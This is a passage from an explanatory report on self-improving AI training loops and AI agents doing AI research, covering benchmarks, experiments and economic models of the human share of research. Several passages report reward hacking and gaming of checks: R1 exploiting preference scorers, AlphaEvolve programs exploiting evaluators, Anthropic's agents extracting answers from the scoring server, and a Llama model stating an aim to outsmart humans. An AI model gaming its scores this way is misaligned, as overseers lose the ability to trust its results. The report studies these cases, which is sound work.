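The model had probably seen such reasoning before, though. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the company acknowledges that this text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning and even some answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then select useful habits the model already had. The training also depended on a large set of problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek lists 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 from programming contests, 15,000 in logic and 8,000 in bug fixing.

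DeepSeek added human input to make R1, a model for general use. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and handled everyday requests poorly. For R1, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, another model imitated their rewriting, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also trained models to score helpfulness and safety, but used the preference scores only in the last 400 training steps because R1 learned to exploit them. The additional human work helped greatly with everyday requests but hardly at all with math. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero. On AIME, it scored 79.8 percent, only slightly better than R1-Zero.

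### Absolute Zero: the model asks and Python answers

Four months later, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the collection of problems as well. Their model writes short Python programs and sets itself questions about them. It doesn't need to know the answers, because running a program reveals what it does. One round works as follows:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program $p$ and an input $i$.
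2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different results, the loop discards it. Otherwise the result becomes the output $o = p(i)$.
3. The model then tries to solve the task with one part missing. It has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks each attempt. If the model was looking for an input, any input that gives the right output counts.
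5. Training rewards the model both for its solutions and for the tasks it proposed.

The reward for proposing depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts that succeeded:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves in seven earns 0.125. A task that it always or never solves earns nothing. As the model improves, its old tasks become too easy to earn much, so it has to write harder ones.

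The team supplied only one example, a program that returns its own input, and says the loop could have started without it. They tried the method on several open models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen series. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in code improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent in mathematics, which it had not practiced directly. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems supplied by people.

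The results differed by subject. In coding, the self-taught model was ahead by only 0.3 points. In mathematics, the self-taught model scored 39.1, while three models trained on human mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8. Practice on self-made coding tasks therefore substituted for human coding problems, but only partly for human mathematics problems.

The gains depended heavily on the size and quality of the pretrained model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points.

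Training the model to propose good tasks helped only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve tasks but only prompted it to write them, its average score was 1.4 points lower than when they trained it to do both (45.4 versus 46.8). Removing the earlier tasks from the prompt lowered the average by 3.0 points, probably because the new tasks became less varied.

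Python does what the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. People wrote it once, and it can check any number of answers. But the team concluded that the loop still needs human oversight, after the Llama model wrote during one task that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Test scores can rise without anyone reading such output, so the loop can lose this human input without performing worse on the tests.

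*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same approach to another environment, a search engine. The model writes its own questions and is trained to answer them by searching. The loop needs no human-written questions or answers, but it needs the documents that the search returns.

### Letting the model's answers vote

Mathematics questions in ordinary language have no equivalent of running the program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the checker with a vote. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the ten answers agrees with it, the Challenger earns

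$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions too similar to others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the loop keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree, and the Solver trains on them.

The method worked well at first. On the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached an average of about 49 on mathematics tests, compared with about 46 for Absolute Zero, which had the advantage of a real checker but practiced on code. It didn't keep working, as the average scores after each round show:

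| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Huang and colleagues point out that larger models peaked later. The evidence for this is weak, since the middle model's second round beat its first by only 0.01 points. The table shows more clearly that most of the improvement came in the first round, and that every model was still far better after four rounds than at the start.

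The design suggests one cause of the decline. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the Solver's answers, and the majority answer, which serves as the label, is most likely to be wrong on those questions. The labels therefore become less reliable as the Challenger improves. Nothing inside the loop can detect this, so the researchers used tests with human-approved answers to find the peak.

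In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used one model to both write and solve problems, giving it only a prompt that named a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model answered each question four times, and answers that matched the majority were rewarded. For coding, where checking is often easier than solving, the model wrote five tests along with each problem, and the reward was the share of tests that a solution passed. A computer ran the tests, but the model may have written them incorrectly.

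A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 79.1 to 94.8 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 percent on linear equations. A coding version improved from 32.0 to 39.1 percent on contest problems. Some of the improvement came from better formatting. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right place raised its scores to 82.6 percent on multiplication and 55.3 percent on linear equations. More than two thirds of the gain on linear equations therefore required no judgment about which answers were correct.

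One published example shows how a vote can reward a wrong answer. After 20 steps, the model set itself the problem $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. It worked out the division as about 3.69, but then dropped the decimals and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. The vote rewarded this answer if the other samples also dropped the decimals.

Besides naming a topic, Chen and colleagues had to revise their prompts by hand, especially to get coding tests in a usable format. The algebra prompt specifies integer coefficients, a unique solution and at most two variables. They report the best test score within 100 steps, averaged over three runs, so the stopping point depended on a test set with known answers.

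| What people supplied | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worked solutions in this training | None | None | None | None |
| Problems | Tens of thousands, many from exams and contests | One trivial program | None | None |
| Subject and prompts | Yes | Three kinds of Python task | Mathematics | A topic and detailed instructions |
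| Check on answers | Known answers and tests | Python | None, the answers vote | None for mathematics; a computer runs the model's own tests for code |
| Stopping point | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, using human-made tests | Best score on a test with known answers |

Each of these remaining inputs takes little human time per round. The pretrained model and Python are one-time inputs, and a single prompt can produce thousands of problems. People would have to do more if the loop moved from subject to subject, since each new subject needs a new prompt and a new way to tell when to stop.

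The decline after a few rounds may also be avoidable. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a judge that scores the Solver's answers and keeps learning too. A judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its own biases, so this one learns from pairs of answers where the way they were produced indicates which should be better. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. An answer assembled from subproblems should be better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. With Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar method declined after two.

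This fits the equations of Sun and colleagues, in which a solver gains more when its verifier learns too. It is weaker evidence that a loop can do without outside judgment, because the judge started as a reward model already trained to score answers. People also supplied the two rules about which answer should be better. Those rules are usually but not always right, and applying them in later rounds takes no further human work.

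### Google's test with knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much a loop loses when the model's own judgment replaces true answers. It used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Anna says, "Ben and I are both knaves." A knight couldn't say that, so Anna is a knave, her statement is false, and Ben must be a knight. With eight people, there are 256 possible combinations of knights and knaves.

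The Google team supplied the puzzles, so this experiment tests judging separately from problem writing. They used three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model. Each model wrote eight answers to every training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the usual setting, the loop labeled an answer correct or incorrect if at least 60 percent of the judgments agreed, and discarded it otherwise. Training then made the answers labeled correct more likely than those labeled incorrect. In another version, the model also criticized and revised its wrong answers, and it was trained on pairs in which a revision had apparently fixed a mistake.

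For comparison, the team trained the same models with a program that knew the true answers. All the models in this comparison trained on puzzles with two or three people and took tests with two to eight:

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own judgment | Own judgment with feedback | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
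| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 4-billion-parameter model did better with more training. It scored 44.1 percent after three rounds of training on its own judgment, and a second stage on puzzles with four or five people raised that to 44.8. Using true answers in the second stage raised it to 53.3 percent instead, which produced the widest gap in the study. The fairest comparison at this size gives each method one stage of training, and the scores are then 42.2 percent with the model's own judgment and 46.6 with true answers.

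The two-stage experiment also shows when the true answers mattered:

| First stage, 2 or 3 people | Second stage, 4 or 5 people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | Own judgment | 44.8% |
| True answers | Own judgment | 48.0% |
| Own judgment | True answers | 53.3% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

When the second stage had true answers, leaving them out of the first stage did not hurt the results. Sun and colleagues had found that the timing of outside help hardly mattered, but in this experiment the second stage also had harder puzzles. The model seems to have needed true answers mainly on problems near the limit of its ability, where its own judgment was worst.

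Qi and colleagues take most of these results as evidence of a lasting gap. Their best support comes from giving the 4-billion-parameter model 32 tries at each puzzle. Before training, it found the correct answer at least once for 78.0 percent of puzzles. After three rounds of self-judged training, it did so for 78.8 percent, although its single-try accuracy rose from 31.0 to 44.1 percent. It had become better at giving answers it could already find, but it could solve hardly any new puzzles. The team doesn't report the 32-try figure for training with true answers, so the experiment doesn't show that an outside check would have raised that figure more.

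The 12-billion-parameter model supports a more optimistic reading. It scored 0.8 points below the version with true answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5 percent of the performance with true answers, but that figure includes the model's starting score of 47.5 percent. The model improved by 5.3 points, which is 87 percent of the 6.1-point improvement with true answers. The 4-billion-parameter model achieved 72 percent of the improvement with true answers, and the smallest model gained nothing.

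Better judging explains much of this trend. The smallest model accepted 16 of 50 correct answers, and the middle one accepted 26. After a round of training, the middle model accepted 31 correct answers and 9 of 50 wrong ones, down from 21. Revision also has to fix more answers than it spoils. In a sample of 100 answers from the middle model, one revision corrected 27 mistakes and spoiled 12 correct answers. For the smallest model, the two numbers were close.

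Size alone doesn't explain the result. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters started at 17.3 percent and reached only 19.4 with its own feedback, compared with 30.6 with true answers. It recovered about 16 percent of the possible improvement, much less than the smaller Gemma model did. The result seems to depend on whether a model can already judge the task reasonably well. If so, the gap could close on one task after another as models improve, but it would remain on tasks that are still too hard for them to judge.

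The experiment doesn't show which reading is right for the best models. Its largest model had 12 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's, and the evidence for the near-tie comes from that one model and one type of puzzle. The loops ran for at most three rounds, without tools. The team also tried several thresholds for accepting an answer and reported the best, which can only be identified using true answers. When they trained Gemma on 20,000 more varied reasoning questions, many with answers that are hard to check, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test.

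A program supplied the true answers to these puzzles, so the gap measures what a loop loses without an outside signal, which isn't necessarily what it loses without people. Human judgment would matter more for questions that no program can check, but the study has no true answers for those questions.

### Silver's bet on experience

All these loops still relied on a pretrained model, which had learned from trillions of words of human writing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, wants to do without that human data too. In the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can make AI competent at many things but probably can't take it far beyond human ability. They expect future systems to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

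Silver and Sutton are also skeptical of human ratings, because a person who rates a plan before anyone has tried it will reject good ideas they don't recognize as good. They would rather base rewards on measured results, such as a learner's exam scores or a patient's heart rate. People would stop supplying examples and doing most of the checking, but a user would still state the goal and give feedback that adjusts which measurements count toward it. Silver and Sutton suggest that a little of this feedback could direct a great deal of independent learning.

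Silver later founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build AI that learns without human data. This goal is stricter than the first position, which allows one-time human inputs of any size. Silver is evidently confident in the approach, but only a working system could show that it extends beyond games. The most convincing result would be a system that started with no human text and learned something useful in a field where nobody had written down the rules.

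Such a system would still need an environment to learn in. The rules of Go fit on a page, but a useful simulation of a cell or an economy depends on decades of human measurements and theories. Where the simulation is wrong, a program that maximizes its reward may learn to exploit the error. With a learned simulation, like those of MuZero and Dreamer, people don't have to write the rules, but the system needs recordings of the real environment or access to it.

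Designing rewards also takes human work. For example, people picked the 12 milestones that Dreamer was rewarded for reaching. A system that had never read human text would have to learn a language from people before they could tell it what they wanted. Until then, someone would have to turn each goal into a reward by hand.

A system that is supposed to learn everything will keep needing human input if people have to build a new simulation and a new reward for every field. Absolute Zero suggests a way to avoid some of this work, because a model that can write programs can also write simulations. Running a simulation in Python shows that the code works, but checking that it matches the world takes experiments, and someone or something has to decide which experiments are worth doing.

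## AI agents that choose and judge experiments, 2025 and 2026

Research taste is the input most often named as one that must come from people. TastyBench, a test described below, divides it into strategic taste, which is for choosing what goal to pursue, and tactical taste, which is for working out how to reach it. AI agents now do enough AI research for people to test both kinds, and most of the agents' successes so far have been tactical.

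### Loops with a fixed measure

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, and in each round a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator then runs and scores the new versions. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs and continue without anyone reading them.

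AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that step 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind says such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling method that AlphaEvolve found also recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Gemini is therefore helping to build its successors, although a 1 percent saving in training time speeds up the next round very little.

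Users of AlphaEvolve supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that the system can't change. In practice, people keep revising these inputs. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, gave 11 mathematicians access for three months, and the mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. Experts inside Google had already found that a first attempt often left out important constraints. Programs also sometimes raised their scores by exploiting the evaluator, for example by returning an unexpected type of data.

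Even a clear goal could need rewording. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did better when the experts had it improve a search program with a time limit than when they asked for the best arrangement directly. Google then built such lessons into an AI assistant that drafts the starting program and evaluation function from a plain description, and the user tests and corrects the drafts. The study had no comparison runs that kept the first setup unchanged, so it doesn't show how much the human revisions improved the results.

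In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy (2026), a cofounder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent does AI research on a very small scale. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result is better, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. A person writes the agent's instructions but doesn't edit the code. The agent can edit only one file, so it can't change the data preparation or the evaluation (techntrek, 2026). The evaluation measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Results are in bits per byte, so they stay comparable even if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

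Most of the agent's ideas failed. VibeCode HQ, a blog, reports that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes in one run and 29 of 276 in another. According to the software company Verdent, a two-day run of 700 experiments produced 20 improvements, which together cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent found these improvements on a 12-layer model and they carried over to a 24-layer one, so they weren't just lucky results from testing many changes on the same data.

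An agent that can test an idea in five minutes needs little judgment about which ideas to try. It can make progress even if 97 percent of its ideas fail, because the score shows which ones work. The same approach also works on ordinary software. Willison (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant of autoresearch to make the company's template engine 53 percent faster.

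Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result of 52 times is weak evidence of how much Claude could speed up real training runs. But every model started from the same code, so the increase from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this kind of work.

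### Anthropic's automated researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is an open problem in AI safety, and people will face a similar one if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. The teacher looked at pairs of chat answers and labeled the one people would prefer, often incorrectly. The student had to learn from these labels and end up better than its teacher. The team measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

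$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

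Each agent worked on its own isolated computer. It proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained models and analyzed the results, then sent its predictions to a separate server that held the correct answers and returned only a score. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. The team gave them no fixed procedure, because in earlier trials prescribed steps had made them rush into full training runs. Without one, they tended to run a small test first. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples, favoring those that the teacher had labeled the same way as similar examples. Similarity was measured using the strong model's internal representations.

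The comparison with the two researchers favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were in effect using the test data to choose their methods, which inflates the score.

Wen and colleagues tested how well the progress generalized by applying two of the methods to mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses from before training, which were much worse on code.

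The team then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, and it had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment. At production scale, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the large model's preferences was too crude, and they hadn't tried others. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97. So the agents' research succeeded by the measure they were given, but it hasn't yet improved a real product.

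The agents also found ways to cheat. An agent could change its prediction for a single example, submit again, and learn the correct answer from whether the score went up. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see if they worked, which made the weak teacher's labels unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they fixed the environment, the agents found new ones. The verifier was therefore a recurring human input in this experiment, even though checking each submission took no human time.

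People also helped with selection by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and their scores rose more slowly and ended lower. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than the vague directions, partly because those ideas also clustered around a few approaches.

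Wen and colleagues therefore ask whether research like this needs taste or only diversity. Their results suggest that diversity is enough when a problem has a reliable score. The score could separate good ideas from bad ones, and the human directions mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing. If so, a list of directions that someone writes once, or that a program draws at random from published papers, might do nearly as well.

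Anthropic later described setting directions as the only meaningful human role in the project, but noted that people had also chosen the problem and created the scoring. Those two choices contributed a lot to the project's results. Wen and colleagues point out that most safety research has no score that a server can return in seconds. They expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing good measures.

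### Choosing the next step

Researchers also make many smaller choices each day, such as what to try after an experiment fails. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these choices, using records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour that set the work back. It gave various Claude models the record up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

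Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 reached 55 percent, Opus 4.7 reached 59 percent, and Mythos Preview reached 64 percent in April 2026.

Every case was one where the researcher had chosen badly, so a second researcher of equal skill would probably also have beaten the first more than half the time. The figures therefore don't mean that the models have better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic makes this point too, and it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The models won only about 20 percent of those.

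A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose the two sets are typical of their kinds, and a share $w$ of all moments are ones where the researcher is about to go wrong. Then a model like Mythos Preview would beat the researcher in a share

$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w)$$

of all moments. This exceeds one half only if $w$ is above 68 percent, so researchers would have to be wrong about two times in three. But the 20 percent has the opposite bias. A model can't improve much on a choice that was already strong, and one that suggests the same step hasn't beaten it. Neither figure shows who has the better judgment overall.

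The change over time is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 51 and 64 percent about one time in thirty, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge is also a Claude model, so it might prefer suggestions that resemble its own. Even a perfect score would show only good judgment about steps within a session, since a person had already chosen what each session was about.

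### Predicting which ideas will work

TastyBench tested whether models can recognize an important idea before seeing its results. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning methods for language models by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. A model then read short summaries of the ideas, two at a time, and picked the more promising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, all from 2025, were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, and more technical detail didn't help much. When Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, where 1 would be perfect.

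The developers conclude only that these models did not have superhuman taste. No people took the test, so human experts might do just as badly. Citations also depend on things besides the quality of an idea, such as how well known its authors are.

By October 2026, researchers had begun to train models for this skill. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the way a small language model is built or trained. Another model wrote the code for each change, and the change counted as good if the small model then predicted text better.

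Reinforcement learning on real results alone might have needed 25,600 test runs, each of which can take about 45 hours on an advanced GPU, at a total cost of more than $16 million. The team therefore had a frozen model, GPT-6 Sol, use a list of 100 real experiments to predict the result of each proposal. These predictions served as rewards for Qwen3.8-27B, the model being trained. At three points during training, the team ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the list, which brought it to 200 experiments.

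The trained model then made proposals for tasks it hadn't seen before. These are the results for ordinary language models, which write one token after another:

| Model making the proposals | Average gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 past experiments | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
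| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 past experiments | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The trained model's average gain was more than twice that of GPT-6 Sol, the model that had supplied its rewards. But when GPT-6 Sol could see past experiments, the trained model beat it in only 51.7 percent of the test situations, so its higher average must come from winning by larger margins than it loses by. That suits research, where one large improvement can make up for several failures. The skill also carried over to a family of models left out of training, where the average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for the best alternative.

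The system needed the real experiments. In a version that never received new results, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72 percent to 37 percent, worse than guessing. In one case, it expected a change to the training method to help NanoChat, one of the model families, but the change made the models worse. NanoChat's share of the training proposals still rose from 30 to 79 percent. In the full version, the first round of real tests exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8 percent.

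This is the problem of a model learning to exploit a fixed judge, and a small outside signal was enough to control the problem. The model made about 24,600 proposals during training, and the team ran only 100 new experiments to correct the predictor. The signal had to continue, but it came from training small models on computers, so it required no human judgment. People had chosen the tasks and the measure in advance. Lin and colleagues tested only single proposals, not whole research projects in which an agent has to decide what to investigate.

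### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The team, from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, wanted questions with no automatic score and no published answer, so it found two research groups that had submitted still-unpublished papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each group wrote out its main research question without hinting at a solution, and an agent tried to answer it and write a paper. One of the human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

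The team preferred this to submitting AI-written papers to a conference, because conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers control by changing the model's weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a separate GPU budget, and full access to a computer and the web. It could ask for reviews from a copy of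 itself that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

Both papers failed, with the personality paper scoring 2 and the paper on tables scoring 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering went well, which surprised most of the colleagues the team had asked for predictions. The agents fixed broken GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early ones.

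The agents' trouble began when those ideas didn't work immediately. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests, some with artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue in a paper that the kind of alarm it had been asked for couldn't work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

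Over about fifteen rounds, the reviewing copy never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In response, the two agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they might have favored their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A software fault also wiped the agents' working memory 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. The team doubts that this mattered, but the run with more interruptions got the lower score, and two runs are too few to tell whether the fault had an effect.

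A repeat of the question about tables, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same failures, which makes the fault a less likely explanation. This agent did find realistic data, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on small trials, which left little for testing its best idea properly.

These models date from mid-2026, and newer ones have appeared since, including the GPT-6 models that Lin and colleagues used. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, though Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Models improved clearly on the next-step test within six months, so the exact scores may soon be out of date.

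The contrast with Anthropic's automated researcher is harder to dismiss, because those agents ran on Opus 4.6, an older model than the one that failed in the Princeton-led study, and still far exceeded the human result. Many of their ideas didn't work either, but they could use a score to see which ones to drop and how far they still had to go. The agents in the Princeton-led study had to decide for themselves whether a failed test meant that the idea was bad or the test was too small, and they usually concluded that the idea was bad.

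### When a score can stand in for judgment

If AI reviews of research were reliable, they could supply the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a generation-verification gap, since the agents' reviews identified faults the agents couldn't fix. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the agents can review well or would reject any paper. The reviews also mixed the most serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports.

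Agents can also try to build a verifier themselves. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take an answer and damage it in one specific way, such as removing required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good verifier should prefer the original. The method generates many candidate verifiers, scores each on the kind of damage it detects worst, and chooses the one with the highest score. This guards against blind spots, which can ruin an improvement loop. Answers revised with the chosen verifier's help beat the model's direct answers in 59 percent of comparisons for a small Qwen model and 57 percent for a larger one, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. These gains are modest, and the tasks were much shorter than a research project.

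Agents can therefore choose most experiments when a reliable score exists and trying an idea takes few resources. When each trial takes many resources, a model can learn to predict which ones are worth running, as long as it is continually corrected using real results. People still choose the problem, decide what to measure, and notice when a rising score no longer means progress. On open-ended questions, they also have to judge when the evidence is strong enough to abandon an idea.

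How much this limits AI development depends on how much of the work can be scored. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI research requires the open-ended work they tested. Faster training and better text prediction are easy to measure, and agents already improve both. It is harder to measure whether a new model is honest, or whether a safety method will still work on a more capable system, so progress on these may lag in a loop that improves only what it can measure.

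## Human research time in models of automated AI development

Economists and forecasters have modeled how fast AI development could go if AI does most of the research and people do the rest. Most of these models represent the need for human inputs with one number, $h$, the share of research work that only people can do. $h$ would reach zero if AI eventually did all the research, but it would stay above zero if research taste always had to come from people, and the forecast would then depend on how large $h$ remained.

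### How a small human share limits speed

The effect of $h$ depends on whether more AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains that an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. If human work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI work, a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of AI work to human work by $\sigma$ percent. At $\sigma = 0$ the ratio can't change, because the job needs both in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

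Suppose an AI company has a fixed research staff, and AI takes over every task except a share $h$, measured by the hours the tasks took when people did everything. If AI can do unlimited amounts of its own tasks, which ignores any shortage of computers, the staff move all their time to the tasks that only they can do. When $h$ is 20 percent, those tasks get five times as much work as before.

If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, extra AI work adds nothing without human work to match it, so total output can't grow more than the human part. When people move all their time to the share $h$ of the work that they still do, output can rise to at most $1/h$ times its original level. That limit is 5 times when people do 20 percent of the work and 20 times when they do 5 percent.

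At $\sigma = 0.5$, AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. Let $r_i$ be the amount of work on task $i$, with $r_i = 1$ for every task before automation. Output is then

$$R = \frac{1}{\int_0^1 \frac{1}{r_i}\,di}.$$

The AI's tasks add nothing to the integral, because $r_i$ is unlimited there. The human tasks make up a share of 0.2 and each has $r_i = 5$, so the integral is $0.2 \times \frac15 = 0.04$, and output is 25 times its old level. If people do 5 percent of the work, the same calculation gives 400. The ceiling has become $1/h^2$. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves the general formula for any $\sigma$ below 1:

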